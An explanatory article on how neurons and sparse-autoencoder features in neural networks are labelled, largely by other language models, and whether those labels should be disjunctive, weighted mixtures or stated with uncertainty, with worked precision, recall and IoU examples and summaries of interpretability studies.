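# Should explanations of neurons and features be allowed to be disjunctive or uncertain?

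## How neurons and features get labels, and four forms a label can take

Researchers who study the inner workings of neural networks label parts of them with short descriptions of what each part responds to, such as "text about ships". They label hundreds of thousands of parts, too many to inspect by hand, so they mostly use other AI models to help. Most labels name one concept, but many parts respond to several unrelated things, and the evidence behind a label is often a handful of text snippets. Some researchers therefore write labels that join concepts with "or", give each concept a share or a weight, or state how likely the label is to be right. These labels can be more accurate, but they take more effort to understand.

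### Neurons, features and superposition

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. Each layer contains neurons. A neuron takes in numbers from earlier in the network and computes one number, its activation, for each token. When the activation is high, the neuron "fires". GPT-2 XL, an early language model from OpenAI, has 48 layers of 6,400 neurons each, 307,200 in total.

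*Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues, 2023) calls a neuron monosemantic if it fires for exactly one property of the input and polysemantic if it fires for several unrelated ones. It reports neurons in the middle layers of language models that look dedicated to a single property, such as whether a text is Python code. Other neurons are clearly polysemantic. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes one in an image-recognition network that responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Another, in a small language model, responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests (the messages a browser sends to ask for a web page) and Korean text.

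The usual explanation is superposition, in which a network stores more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept its own combination of neurons. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) worked out the idea using very small networks, one of which had to fit five concepts into two dimensions. When concepts outnumber neurons, each concept cannot have its own neuron, as *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) illustrates with three colours in two dimensions.

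In that example, the activations of two neurons can be treated as a point in the plane, with the three colours assigned directions 120 degrees apart: red (1, 0), green (−0.5, 0.87) and blue (−0.5, −0.87). The network's reading for a colour is how far the point lies along that colour's direction, with negative values set to zero. If only red is present, the reading for red is 1 and the other two are set from −0.5 to 0. If red and green are both present, they interfere, and each of their readings drops to 0.5. The scheme works as long as the colours rarely occur together, a condition called sparsity, which is why *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) names rare concepts as the natural candidates for it. The individual neurons are hard to describe, however, because the first changes its value for all three colours and the second for both green and blue.

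In their review *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) say it remains unclear whether superposition is how networks actually work or only a useful way to think about them. Neurons can also become polysemantic without superposition. Bricken and colleagues consider a network with a single on-off neuron and four equally common kinds of input, A, B, C and D, each followed by a different token. If the neuron fires only for A, the network predicts perfectly on A and must guess among three tokens the rest of the time. Its average loss, the penalty that training reduces, is then ¾ × ln 3, or about 0.82. If the neuron fires for A or B, the network always guesses between two tokens, and the loss is ln 2, or about 0.69. Training therefore favours a neuron that fires for A or B, and a label containing "or" describes that neuron correctly.

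Another response to polysemantic neurons is to look for better units. A sparse autoencoder is a small second network that researchers train on the activations of one layer. It rewrites the layer's list of activations, x, as a sum:

x ≈ b + f₁(x)·d₁ + f₂(x)·d₂ + …

Here b is a constant, each d is a fixed direction in the space of activations, and each f(x) is zero or positive. Training rewards an accurate sum and penalises large values of f, so only a few are nonzero on any token. Each direction is a feature, and its f is the feature's activation. Bricken and colleagues trained their autoencoders on 8 billion samples from a layer of 512 neurons and looked most closely at a version with 4,096 features, which they judged more monosemantic than the neurons. Neurons are still in use, and Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that they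 are as sparse a set of building blocks as autoencoder features. The same labelling methods work for both, because a neuron and a feature each yield one number per input. Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, call anything that does this a unit.

### How one model labels another's neurons

The procedure behind most current labels dates from May 2023, when Bills, Cammarata and colleagues at OpenAI labelled every neuron in GPT-2 XL (*Language models can explain neurons in language models*). They ran 60,000 random 64-token excerpts from the model's training text through it and recorded each neuron's activation on each token (described in Lee, Oikarinen and colleagues, 2023, *The Importance of Prompt Tuning for Automated Neuron Explanations*). For each neuron, they selected the five excerpts with the highest activations.

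GPT-4, a much larger model, then received those five excerpts as a list of tokens with an activation beside each one. According to Zhang and Wang (2026) in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, the team set negative activations to zero, scaled the positive ones to run from 0 to 10 and converted them to whole numbers. For neurons that fired on fewer than a fifth of the tokens, the prompt listed only the tokens with non-zero values, to avoid long runs of zeros. GPT-4 answered with a short phrase, which became the label.

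To test the label, the team gave it to GPT-4 with new excerpts but no activations. GPT-4 had to simulate the neuron by predicting a whole number from 0 to 10 for every token. The score is the Pearson correlation between the predicted and true activations, which is 1 if they rise and fall exactly in step and 0 if they have no linear relation. The team computed it either on five random excerpts or on five random and five top-activating ones. The top-activating excerpts were added because a neuron that fires rarely may not fire at all in five random excerpts.

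A good correlation shows that a label predicts when the neuron fires, but not whether the neuron affects the model's output. The team had a test for that, which took more compute. They replaced the neuron's real activations with the simulated ones, measured how much the model's next-token predictions changed, and compared this with the change from replacing the activations with the neuron's average. *Automated Interpretability* (Atkinson and Feucht, 2024) reports that the team found correlation a reasonable proxy for this test and mostly used correlation.

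OpenAI's summary page, *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, reports that the vast majority of labels scored poorly, and that over 1,000 of the 307,200 neurons had a label that scored 0.8 or more. Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, count about 1,700 at that level, which is still well under one per cent. The average score was about 0.15, according to *Neuropsychology and Explainability of AI* (2024), and it fell from the early layers to the late ones.

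The low scores could be due to either the labeller or the neurons. GPT-4 wrote worse labels than people, but people's labels also scored low. Changing the prompt made little difference. Lee and colleagues tried four other formats with GPT-4 as the labeller, and the average score on randomly chosen neurons was between 0.119 and 0.124 for all five formats. The OpenAI team also searched layer 10 for combinations of neurons that would be easy to label. Atkinson and Feucht give an average score of 0.718 for these, against 0.147 for the layer's single neurons. The comparison favours the combinations because the search optimised the score itself, but it still suggests that much of the problem was the choice of unit. Labelling models have improved a great deal since GPT-4, so 0.15 is not necessarily a ceiling for single neurons.

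Scoring has become cheaper too. In detection, a model reads a passage and answers whether the unit fires anywhere in it. In fuzzing, some tokens in the passage are marked, and the model answers whether they fit the label. EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, puts the cost of labelling 1.5 million GPT-2 features at $1,300 with an open model, against about $200,000 for earlier methods. But Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, examined 1,001 fuzzing runs stored on Neuronpedia, a public website for browsing labelled units, and found that the non-firing examples had more marks than the firing ones. A rule that used only the number of marks and the usual number for non-firing examples had a balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on firing and on non-firing examples) of 0.969, against 0.838 for the language models that read the labels. Chen concludes that the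 level of such a score reveals little about the label, though rankings based on these scores may still be sound.

Labels are short partly because the people who build these tools choose to make them so. One of Neuronpedia's own labelling methods requires concise labels, and in May 2025 Neuronpedia changed its version of the OpenAI method to ask for more concise ones. OpenAI listed its focus on short labels as a limitation of its work, because a neuron may represent many distinct concepts. The score does not require a single concept, since, as Zhang and Wang point out, a unit with five unrelated triggers can score as well as a unit with one if the label lists all five.

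### Precision, recall and IoU on an invented neuron

Counts from an invented example make it easier to compare kinds of label. A neuron is tested on 100,000 passages, none of which is about both ships and contracts. It fires on 1,000 of them: 600 of the 800 about ships, 300 of the 500 about contracts, and 100 scattered over unrelated subjects.

We can treat the label "ships" as a prediction that the neuron fires on every passage about ships and on no others. Precision is the share of ship passages on which the neuron fires, 600 of 800, or 0.75. Recall is the share of the neuron's firings that occur on ship passages, 600 of 1,000, or 0.60. Intersection over union (IoU) combines the two by dividing the number of ship passages on which the neuron fires (600) by the number of passages that are about ships, make the neuron fire, or both (800 + 1,000 − 600 = 1,200), which gives 0.50.

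| Label | Passages that fit | Firings among them | Precision | Recall | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ships | 800 | 600 | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| contracts | 500 | 300 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.25 |
| ships or contracts | 1,300 | 900 | 0.69 | 0.90 | 0.64 |
| any text | 100,000 | 1,000 | 0.01 | 1.00 | 0.01 |

Recall alone is a bad guide because a label that fits everything covers every firing, as the last row shows. Precision alone doesn't penalize a label for being too narrow. Oikarinen and colleagues give the example of a neuron that fires on pictures of pets. On their six test pictures, the label "dog" misses the cat but still has a precision of 1, the same as the correct label "pet". Only IoU gives "pet" the single highest score. Of the 18 measures they tested, IoU was one of five that reliably dropped when they made a correct label too narrow or too broad.

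A label that is too broad can still get a high correlation score, because a few excerpts seldom include the cases where the label fails. Zhang and Wang cite a feature that fires on "stop" only in phrases such as "don't stop" and "can't stop", yet the label "stop" scores highly for it. Precision and recall can also swap meanings between papers. Gurnee and colleagues treat the neuron as a detector of the concept, so what they call precision is what most work on labels calls recall.

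### Four ways to describe the same neuron

The single-concept label for the invented neuron is "ships", which is short and covers the largest group of firings. A reader who relies on it will be surprised by 400 of the 1,000 firings, 300 of them on contracts.

A disjunctive explanation joins concepts with "or", as in "ships or contracts". Adding the second concept raises recall from 0.60 to 0.90 and IoU from 0.50 to 0.64, but lowers precision from 0.75 to 0.69. The reader now has to keep two subjects in mind, and the label doesn't show that one accounts for twice as many firings as the other.

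A mixture explanation attaches numbers to the concepts it lists, and these can be shares or rates. "Ships 60%, contracts 30%, other 10%" gives each subject's share of the firings, which helps a reader who sees the neuron fire guess the subject. "Fires on 75% of passages about ships and 60% of those about contracts" gives rates, which help a reader guess whether the neuron will fire on a given passage. Published methods differ in the same way. *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons* (2024) describes a neuron by a weighted sum, such as w₁ × dog + w₂ × pet, and predicts its activation by multiplying each weight by the probability that the concept is present. With the two rates as weights, the prediction is 0.75 for a passage that is certainly about ships, and 0.30 for one with an even chance of being about contracts and no chance of being about ships. *NeuronScope* (2026) sorts the texts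 that strongly activate a neuron into groups and labels each group separately. A mixture can also tie each concept to a range of activations, if one subject produces strong firings and another weak ones.

An uncertain explanation states how likely it is to be right. Suppose a researcher has read only five of the neuron's firings, picked at random, and all five are about ships. Before reading them, the researcher considered two explanations equally likely. If the neuron responds only to ships, 90% of its firings are about ships and the rest are noise, so the chance of five ships in a row is 0.9⁵ ≈ 0.59. If it responds to ships and contracts, which is the true explanation, only 60% are about ships, and the chance is 0.6⁵ ≈ 0.08. The label should therefore be "ships only, 88%; ships and contracts, 12%". The researcher could also express doubt with a prediction set, a list of candidate labels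 built to contain the right one with a stated probability, such as 90%.

### Two meanings of "or"

In a disjunctive explanation, "ships or contracts" means that the neuron responds to both subjects. The same words can also express a researcher's uncertainty about which one of the two the neuron responds to.

The second meaning comes up easily. Suppose a researcher has seen a different neuron fire on just three passages, all of them agreements to hire a cargo ship. Each passage is about both a ship and a contract, so "ships or contracts" fairly reports what the researcher knows. Two more passages could settle which it is. If the neuron fires on a sailor's memoir but not on an employment contract, the label becomes "ships".

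A researcher who reads five random firings of the invented neuron has about a one in six chance of seeing no contracts (0.7⁵ ≈ 0.17), and might then settle on "ships". With twenty firings, the chance is below one in a thousand. More data can therefore remove doubt about whether contracts belong in the label, but the "or" stays because the neuron does fire on both. Even a larger collection of text may not help if the researcher sees only the strongest firings. The 2023 procedure showed GPT-4 the top five, and if ships happen to produce the strongest firings, more text will only turn up more ships.

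Percentages are ambiguous in the same way. In a mixture, "ships 60%" is a share of the firings, and it settles near 0.60 as the count grows. In an uncertain label, "ships 60%" is the probability that "ships" is the right answer, and with enough evidence it moves towards 0 or 1. A reader who mistakes a mixture for doubt will expect further study to settle on one concept, while a reader who makes the opposite mistake will expect the neuron to fire on contracts when it may never do so. The same confusion can arise when a researcher builds a prediction set. If every candidate is a single concept, the set {ships, contracts} does not contain the right label for the invented neuron, whatever probability is attached to the set, because the right label is "ships or contracts", which has to be a candidate itself.

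## Where single-concept labels fail, for neurons and for learned features

Someone who sees a neuron labeled "ships" will expect it to fire on text about ships and little else, whether the firing is weak or strong, including in text the researchers never examined. They may also assume that the neuron makes the model more likely to write about ships. A few strong firings from one body of text are little evidence for most of these expectations. Researchers have since tested each one separately.

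### Firing on the concept and on little else

Huang and colleagues made the basic expectation testable by treating a label as standing for a set of strings. For example, "years between 2000 and 2003" stands for "2000", "2001", "the year before 2002" and so on. The label is right if the neuron's activation is above zero on every string in the set and on no other string.

"Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons" tested 300 of the GPT-2 XL neurons whose OpenAI labels had scored at least 0.8. To test for false positives, where the label predicts a firing that doesn't happen, GPT-3.5 listed 20 words or phrases that fit each label and put each into a sentence. To test for misses, GPT-3.5 judged whether the label covered tokens from a large corpus on which the neuron fired. Precision averaged 0.64, so the neurons did not fire on more than a third of the strings that should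 have activated them. A neuron labelled "days of the week", for example, fired on Wednesday but not on Thursday. Recall averaged 0.50, so half of the firings were on something the label left out. The labels still did much better than labels paired with neurons at random, with an average F1 score, which combines precision and recall, of 0.56 compared with zero.

OpenAI's own score did not reveal these errors. Its correlation with F1 across the 300 labels was −0.1, although the scores all lay between 0.8 and 1, a narrow range that makes any correlation hard to detect. Huang and colleagues explain the failure with a neuron that fires only on "2000" but has the label "year 2000 and 2001". The five top-activating excerpts used for scoring will all contain "2000". If one excerpt in a thousand contains "2001", the chance that the five random excerpts include one is 1 − 0.999⁵, or about 0.5%, so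 the label can get a perfect score the other 99.5% of the time.

The test is strict because it counts any activation above zero as firing, whereas GPT-4 had seen only the most strongly activating excerpts. But *FADE* (Puri, Jain and colleagues, 2025) found a similar problem using a measure that gives more weight to strong activations. This measure, called purity, is low if unrelated texts activate a unit as strongly as texts about the labelled concept do. Among neuron labels for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a newer and larger model than GPT-2 XL, many with high simulation scores had low purity. Keeping only the top tenth of labels by simulation score made purity worse.

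Some labels are too vague to test properly. More than 30% of OpenAI's labels contain the phrase "related to". Huang and colleagues ask whether "mentions of pizza and related food items" includes all Italian food, the ingredients of pizza, or both. It's also unclear whether a neuron labeled "sentence-ending punctuation, specifically periods" should fire on a question mark.

### Weak firings and unfamiliar text

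People tend to check labels on the inputs where the labels are most likely to hold. *Beyond Top Activations*, by Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues, notes that human raters typically see only the inputs with the highest activations, which makes their ratings unreliable. Puri and colleagues describe earlier work in which labellers who saw only top examples wrote concise labels that missed part of what the feature responded to, while those who saw a random sample of its activations wrote labels that covered more. A label can therefore be short because of how the examples were sampled. The strongest activations may also account for only a small part of a neuron's effect.

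The choice of text matters at least as much. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) studied a Google language model that turns each sentence into 768 numbers, and treated each number as a neuron. They ran 624,712 sentences through it from four collections: questions from the website Quora, two sets of Wikipedia text, and online novels. The Quora questions that most strongly activated neuron 221 asked what a song meant. In one of the Wikipedia sets, the top sentences described events and opened with a date. In the novels, they described people pulling a document out of a briefcase or a walkie-talkie out of a coat. A researcher with only one of these collections would have found a clear and consistent theme, but that theme would have differed from one collection to another.

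To see how common this was, two annotators looked for shared patterns in sets of ten sentences without knowing how each set was chosen. Both found a pattern in 80% of the sets that most strongly activated a neuron, but in only 14% of the sets drawn at random. The 25 neurons they examined had an average of 2.5 distinct patterns each across the four collections. Both annotators also found a pattern in 82% of the top sets for random directions, which are arbitrary weighted mixes of the 768 numbers. A clear theme among the top sentences is therefore poor evidence that the neuron is a meaningful unit.

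Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute the effect mainly to how BERT arranges sentences. Similar sentences lie close together, and each dataset occupies its own region, so the sentences furthest along almost any direction will resemble one another within a dataset but differ between datasets. They advise researchers to test labels on several datasets. A disjunctive label for neuron 221, such as "song meanings, dated events or objects pulled from pockets", would not be a safe fix, because a fifth dataset might well add a fourth theme.

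Some neurons may behave differently. *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024) studies neurons that promote one specific next token, which are more likely to keep the same role across different texts. Its prompts come from the Pile, a large mixture of datasets, and each neuron's top prompts come from at least two parts of it. A neuron whose strongest firings all occur in one kind of text could still be misleading.

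### From what activates a unit to what it does

A label can describe a unit's inputs correctly and still be a bad guide to its effect on the model's output. Huang and colleagues tested this effect by moving activations from one prompt to another. For example, given "The year after 2023 is", the model answers 2024. The researcher records a neuron's activation on "The year after 2000 is" and inserts it while the model processes the 2023 prompt. If the neuron carries the year, the answer should change to 2001.

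The researchers found no task on which changing a single neuron was enough, so they changed groups of neurons whose labels for a concept, such as numbers, verbs or locations, had scored well. On most tasks, these groups had about as much effect as random groups, though labels about numbers did better than chance. The labels had mostly missed the relevant neurons, because the effect was much larger on every task when the researchers ignored the labels and picked neurons by measuring which ones fired on the relevant words. In the first layer, the best 20% of neurons by that measure accounted for 80% of the effect.

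*Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues, 2025) describes a feature whose inputs and outputs differ. It fires mainly on sentences about business and competition, but amplifying it makes the model write about war. The two topics are connected because the feature promotes phrases such as "trade war" and "bidding war", but a label based only on the inputs would leave out war.

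One study compared the usual input-based labels, written from a feature's top-activating texts, with output-based labels, written from the feature's effect on the model's output. One output-based method lists the tokens that the feature's direction most promotes, and the other amplifies the feature and records which tokens become more likely. To test a label, the researchers amplified its feature while the model continued open-ended prompts such as "I think", did the same for two random features, and asked a judge model which of the three sets of texts fitted the label. For one group of features in Gemma-2, a small model from Google, the judge picked the right set 49% of the time with input-based labels and 57% and 55% of the time with the two output-based methods, where guessing would give 33%. Input-based labels usually did better on the opposite test, which measured whether a label could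 be used to write sentences that activate the feature.

They also compared the two kinds of label by hand for 100 features whose labels had passed both tests. The labels were similar in 41% of cases, and in 23% the output label was a more general version of the input label. In another 23% the labels covered different aspects that made sense together, as with "trade war", and in 13% they had no clear relation.

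Labels that combined both sources of evidence did best overall. This supports giving a label two parts, one describing when the feature fires and the other describing what it then does, though these parts are not joined by "or". Some of the gain may come from length. Gur-Arieh and colleagues suggest that a longer label gives the sentence-writing model more chances to include a word that activates the feature. Any label that lists several concepts would have the same advantage on such a test.

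Their output-based labels also revealed another limit of relying on one dataset. Researchers call a feature "dead" if no text in their dataset activates it. The team tested 1,850 supposedly dead features in Gemma-2 and activated 62% of those in the residual stream (the running total that each layer reads and adds to) and 9% of those in another part of the network. Most of the activated features responded to a prompt with a start marker and one other token, so this is weak evidence of how often they fire in ordinary text.

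### Good scores for untrained networks

Labels can also score well when there is nothing interesting to label. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on the Pythia models, a family of open language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They also trained them on copies of these models with random parameters, which cannot do anything useful with language. Some copies kept the trained token embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent each token at the input, and others had random embeddings. As a further control, they gave a trained model new random noise in place of each token's embedding, so the same word looked different every time it appeared.

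They then sampled 100 features from each autoencoder, had a Llama model write the labels, and scored them by fuzzing (the test with marked tokens). The scores for the trained and random versions of the 6.9-billion-parameter model overlapped. The noise control scored near chance, so the scores did reflect something real. In the smallest models, the random versions scored lower than the trained ones, which agrees with Bricken and colleagues' earlier finding that such scores could distinguish a trained one-layer model from a random one.

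The labels for random networks can be accurate, because features in those networks tended to fire on one or a few specific tokens, which a label can name. Even a random network gives the same word similar activations each time it occurs, and an autoencoder can pick that up. In the trained models, features became less tied to single tokens in later layers, as one would expect if they represented more abstract concepts. The scores did not reflect this difference. Heap and colleagues do not deny that autoencoders find learned concepts in trained models, but their results show that a high average score is not enough to establish it. They recommend routinely running the same tests on a random network for comparison.

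### Changing the unit instead of the label

One response is that single-concept labels fail because neurons are the wrong units to label. In theory, if a network represents each concept as a direction and only a few concepts are present at once, a sparse autoencoder should recover one feature per concept, and a single-concept label would then fit each feature.

Puri and colleagues compared 1,000 neurons in one layer of Gemma-2-2B with features from autoencoders trained on the same model, using four measures scored from 0 to 1. Clarity measures how well a unit's activations separate ordinary text from new texts that a language model writes based on the label. Responsiveness measures how well they separate existing texts that contain the concept from existing texts that don't. Purity is the measure described earlier. Faithfulness, as they define it, is how much changing the unit can increase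 the share of the model's outputs that contain the concept.

| Unit | Clarity | Responsiveness | Purity | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons | 0.67 | 0.74 | 0.61 | 0.01 |
| Features, autoencoder with about 16,000 | 0.57 | 0.78 | 0.69 | 0.17 |
| Features, autoencoder with about 65,000 | 0.46 | 0.71 | 0.66 | 0.15 |

The features were purer than the neurons, as the theory predicts, and had more effect on the output, though the researchers scaled neurons and features in different ways. But the features' labels had lower clarity, and the larger autoencoder did worse on every measure than the smaller one. More specific units need more specific labels. For example, one feature fires on the expression "under someone's belt" and is labelled "belt", which is close, but most sentences someone would write about belts will not activate it. Better labellers raised clarity on the smaller autoencoder,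 from 0.39 with a very small Llama model to 0.61 with GPT-4o.

Other problems lie in the features themselves. In feature splitting, a concept that has one feature in a small autoencoder has several in a larger one. In *A is for Absorption* (2024), Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues found one feature for tokens that start with a capital L and another for those that start with a small l. Both are easy to label, and the finer division is more useful for some purposes, but less useful if the network works with the general concept. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) gives the example of punctuation, which can split into separate features for commas, periods and question marks, with none for punctuation as a whole.

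Feature absorption is harder to notice. A feature seems to track a general concept but does not activate in certain cases, where a more specific feature activates instead. Chanin and colleagues reproduced this with four artificial concepts, each a direction at right angles to the others. Concept A was present in 25% of inputs. Concept B was present in 5%, and only when A was present too, just as the word "short" always starts with S.

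An autoencoder could learn one feature for A and one for B, and fire both when B occurs. If every direction has length 1 and every concept has strength 1, the two activations total 0.25 + 0.05 = 0.30 per input on average. The autoencoder could instead fire the A feature only when B is absent and point the B feature in the combined direction of A and B. The B feature then needs an activation of √2, or about 1.41, so the average total is 0.20 + 0.05 × 1.41 ≈ 0.27. Both solutions reproduce the input perfectly, but training penalises total activation and so favours the second, which the autoencoder in the experiment learned. When the four concepts occurred independently, it recovered each of them correctly.

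The same thing happens in real models. In Gemma-2-2B, feature 6510 looks like a detector for tokens that start with S, with an F1 score of 0.81, but it does not fire on "short". A feature for the word "short" fires instead. Its direction contains about a fifth as much of the "starts with S" direction as feature 6510's does, but it fires about five times as strongly, so it gives the model roughly the same information. When the researchers removed the "starts with S" component from the "short" feature, switching that feature off no longer significantly affected the model's ability to name the first letter. They found absorption in every language-model autoencoder they tested, hundreds in all, and more of it in wider and sparser ones.

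An accurate label for feature 6510 would have to read "starts with S, except 'short'", plus any other exceptions, which are hard to find. *SAEBench* (2025), a set of tests for autoencoders, illustrates absorption with a feature that fires on 95% of the tokens that start with S and misses an arbitrary 5%. A researcher who tries 20 such tokens at random has a 36% chance of seeing no exception (0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.36). Absorption also creates a different kind of disjunction from that of a polysemantic neuron, which responds to one concept or another. A split or absorbed concept shows up in one feature or another, so a reader has to check several features to tell whether it is present.

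Researchers need to know whether the label or the unit is at fault before they can decide which to replace. *DECODE* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool for this and applies it to 16,384 features from Gemma-2-9B. Three language models label each feature independently, and each label gets three scores. Human experts then judge a sample of cases, and a classifier extends their judgements to the rest. The experts first look for pairs of features that divide one concept arbitrarily, such as two that fire on different mathematical terms for no apparent reason. Each feature in such a pair would look fine on its own. For the remaining features, the experts decide whether the labels fit. If they don't, the experts decide whether the language models missed a pattern in the spelling or context, or whether the feature has no coherent pattern. A missed pattern calls for a new label, while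 an arbitrary split calls for retraining the autoencoder.

The tool has no category for a feature with two clear but unrelated triggers. Kim and colleagues look for a pattern that a feature's examples share, so a feature that fires on ships and contracts would probably count as noise. But Puri and colleagues accept a feature with several unrelated topics as long as its label names them all. Better units reduce but don't remove the need for such labels. Some researchers have gone back to neurons.

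### The case for short labels as hypotheses

Despite their results, Huang and colleagues accept that OpenAI's labels can be useful for exploring hypotheses about a model. This is probably the best defence of the single-concept label. "Days of the week" is easy to test because it predicts that the neuron will fire on "Thursday", and one sentence was enough to show that it did not. A label that lists four concepts is harder to test, because a researcher has to write test sentences for each and decide what to do if the neuron responds to only three.

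Longer labels also make it easier to explain failures away. With a single-concept label, a researcher has to notice when the concept fails. If they can add another "or" after every surprising firing, they can eventually cover any set of firings without understanding the neuron. BERT's neuron 221 shows how quickly such a list could grow.

This defence holds only if somebody tests the labels. Kim and colleagues note that studies typically inspect around a hundred features by hand, while an autoencoder usually has between 16,384 and 262,144 of them. Most labels are therefore guesses that no person has checked, but they look the same as labels that have survived a test. A refuted label also needs a replacement. For the invented neuron that fires on ships and contracts, a few employment contracts would refute "ships", and the obvious next hypothesis is "ships or contracts".

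## Disjunctive explanations: describing a neuron with "and", "or" and "not"

If a neuron fires on ships and on contracts, a researcher can write "ships or contracts" by hand. This becomes impractical when a neuron has ten triggers, or when there are hundreds of neurons and a thousand concepts to combine. Mu and Andreas (2020) automated the task in *Compositional Explanations of Neurons*. Their program joins concepts with "and", "or" and "not" and searches for the combination that best matches when a neuron fires. It extends Network Dissection, a 2017 method by Bau and colleagues that labels each neuron with the single concept that has the highest IoU.

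### How the search works

Mu and Andreas mainly studied ResNet-18, an image-recognition network trained to classify scenes in photographs, such as a corridor or a swimming hole. They looked at the 512 neurons in its last convolutional layer. Each neuron produces a grid of activations, one for each area of the photograph, so a researcher can check where in the picture it fires. The photographs came from the ADE20K dataset, whose pixel-level annotations use 1,105 concepts, covering types of scene, objects, parts of objects and colours.

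For each neuron, the program works as follows:

1. It stretches the grid to the size of the photograph. The neuron counts as firing on a pixel if its activation there is in its top 0.5% across the whole collection.
2. It computes the IoU of every single concept, counting pixels instead of passages.
3. It keeps the ten best concepts, joins each one to every other concept with "or", "and" or "and not", and computes the IoU of the results.
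4. It keeps the ten best formulas, extends them in the same way, and stops at a chosen maximum length. The formula with the highest IoU becomes the label.

This procedure is a beam search that tests about 33,000 formulas (10 × 1,105 × 3) per round, out of roughly 12 billion possible formulas with three concepts. One neuron's label was "(water OR river) AND NOT blue", which has length three because it contains three concepts.

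Mean IoU rose 68%, from 0.059 for single concepts to 0.099 for formulas of up to ten concepts, and longer formulas added little. Both figures are low, partly because a concept such as "bullring" can cover a whole photograph while the neuron fires on only a small part of it.

The single-concept label for neuron 106 was "bullring", with an IoU of 0.05. The three-concept label, "bullring, pitch or volleyball court", had an IoU of 0.12. The ten-concept formula added baseball fields and tennis and badminton courts, excluded football fields and railings, and had an IoU of 0.17. The single-concept label didn't show that the neuron detects sports fields in general, apart from football fields.

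Longer labels also made neurons easier to tell apart. Fifteen neurons had the single-concept label "pool table", whereas 97% of the three-concept labels belonged to only one neuron. Mu and Andreas take this as evidence that the neurons are specialised. But there are billions of possible formulas, so two neurons would rarely get the same one even if they did nearly the same thing.

Mu and Andreas then read the ten-concept formulas of 128 randomly chosen neurons and judged whether the concepts belonged together. They called 31% of the neurons polysemantic, because at least some of the concepts were unrelated. The other 88 neurons (69%) had learned a meaningful combination. In 50 of these, the words were clearly related, for example by all having to do with bathrooms. In another 28, the words looked unrelated but the pictures shared something the dataset had no name for, such as vertical rails.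 The remaining 10 detected a narrower version of a concept, like water that isn't blue. So for most of the 88, the formula used "or" to describe a single idea.

### Using a formula to change the model's answer

A formula that fits past firings might still fail on new inputs, so Mu and Andreas tested some of their formulas by using them to design inputs that should mislead the network. One neuron that pushes the network towards the answer "clean room" also fires on ice and igloos. When they pasted an igloo into a photograph of a corridor, the network's answer changed from "corridor" to "clean room". The label "clean room" alone would not have suggested this edit. Three other networks did not make the same mistake, but a different edit worked more widely. A neuron for water that isn't blue contributes to the answer "swimming hole", and turning the water blue made many networks answer "grotto".

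They did the same with a language model that predicts whether a second sentence follows from a first, contradicts it or does neither. The concepts for this model were mostly words and parts of speech. One neuron fires when the second sentence contains "nobody" and makes the model more likely to answer "contradiction". When the first sentence was about three women preparing a meal, the model wrongly classified "Nobody but the ladies are cooking" as a contradiction.

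These edits are better evidence than a rise in IoU because they show that a term in the formula corresponds to something the network uses. But there are only a few edits. In the published NeurIPS reviews of *Compositional Explanations of Neurons* (2020), one reviewer called the examples tantalizing and regretted the lack of large-scale measurements.

A high IoU also doesn't mean that a neuron helps the model make correct predictions. The image network was more accurate on inputs that activated its best-explained neurons (a correlation of 0.31 between IoU and accuracy), but the language model was less accurate on such inputs (−0.60). Mu and Andreas suggest that simple rules about words are too crude for judging whether one sentence follows from another, so a neuron that such a rule explains well probably reflects a shortcut.

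### Weaker activations

Explaining only the top 0.5% of a neuron's activations leaves out most of what it does. In *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations*, La Rosa, Gilpin and Capobianco (2023) clustered each neuron's non-zero activations into five ranges, from weak to strong, and searched for a three-concept formula for each range.

Some neurons became more specific as their activations rose. Neuron 455, for example, responds to streets in increasingly specific settings. For weak activations, however, the search often gave many different neurons the same few labels, such as "Black OR Blue OR Grey". When the researchers ran the search on untrained networks, every range got a label of this kind, so they concluded that the search returns these default labels when activations are random. In ResNet-18, 93% of the weakest ranges and 37% of the second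 weakest had default labels. Yet the least informative labels had the best scores, with an average IoU of 0.27 for the weakest range and only 0.09 for the strongest.

La Rosa and colleagues also examined 128 neurons by hand and counted a neuron as polysemantic unless the labels for all five ranges were related. By this stricter standard, about 85% were polysemantic, compared with the earlier figure of 31%. One of them, neuron 368, responds to windmills, closets and amusement parks in different ranges. The researchers warn that these judgements are subjective.

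### Whether the search misses better formulas

A beam search can miss the best formula, because the best three-concept combination may begin with a pair that ranked outside the top ten. A NeurIPS reviewer raised this concern in 2020, and Mu and Andreas agreed in their reply that checking every formula would be preferable but was infeasible.

*Guaranteed Optimal Compositional Explanations for Neurons* (La Rosa and Gilpin, 2026; first released in November 2025) introduces an algorithm that avoids this problem. For each partial formula, it calculates an upper and a lower limit on the IoU that the formula's extensions could reach. If the upper limit for one formula is below the lower limit for another, the first can't lead to the best answer, so the algorithm discards it and all its extensions. It continues until no candidates remain. With 1,198 concepts that often overlapped, this took about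 1.6 hours per neuron, roughly as long as the original beam search.

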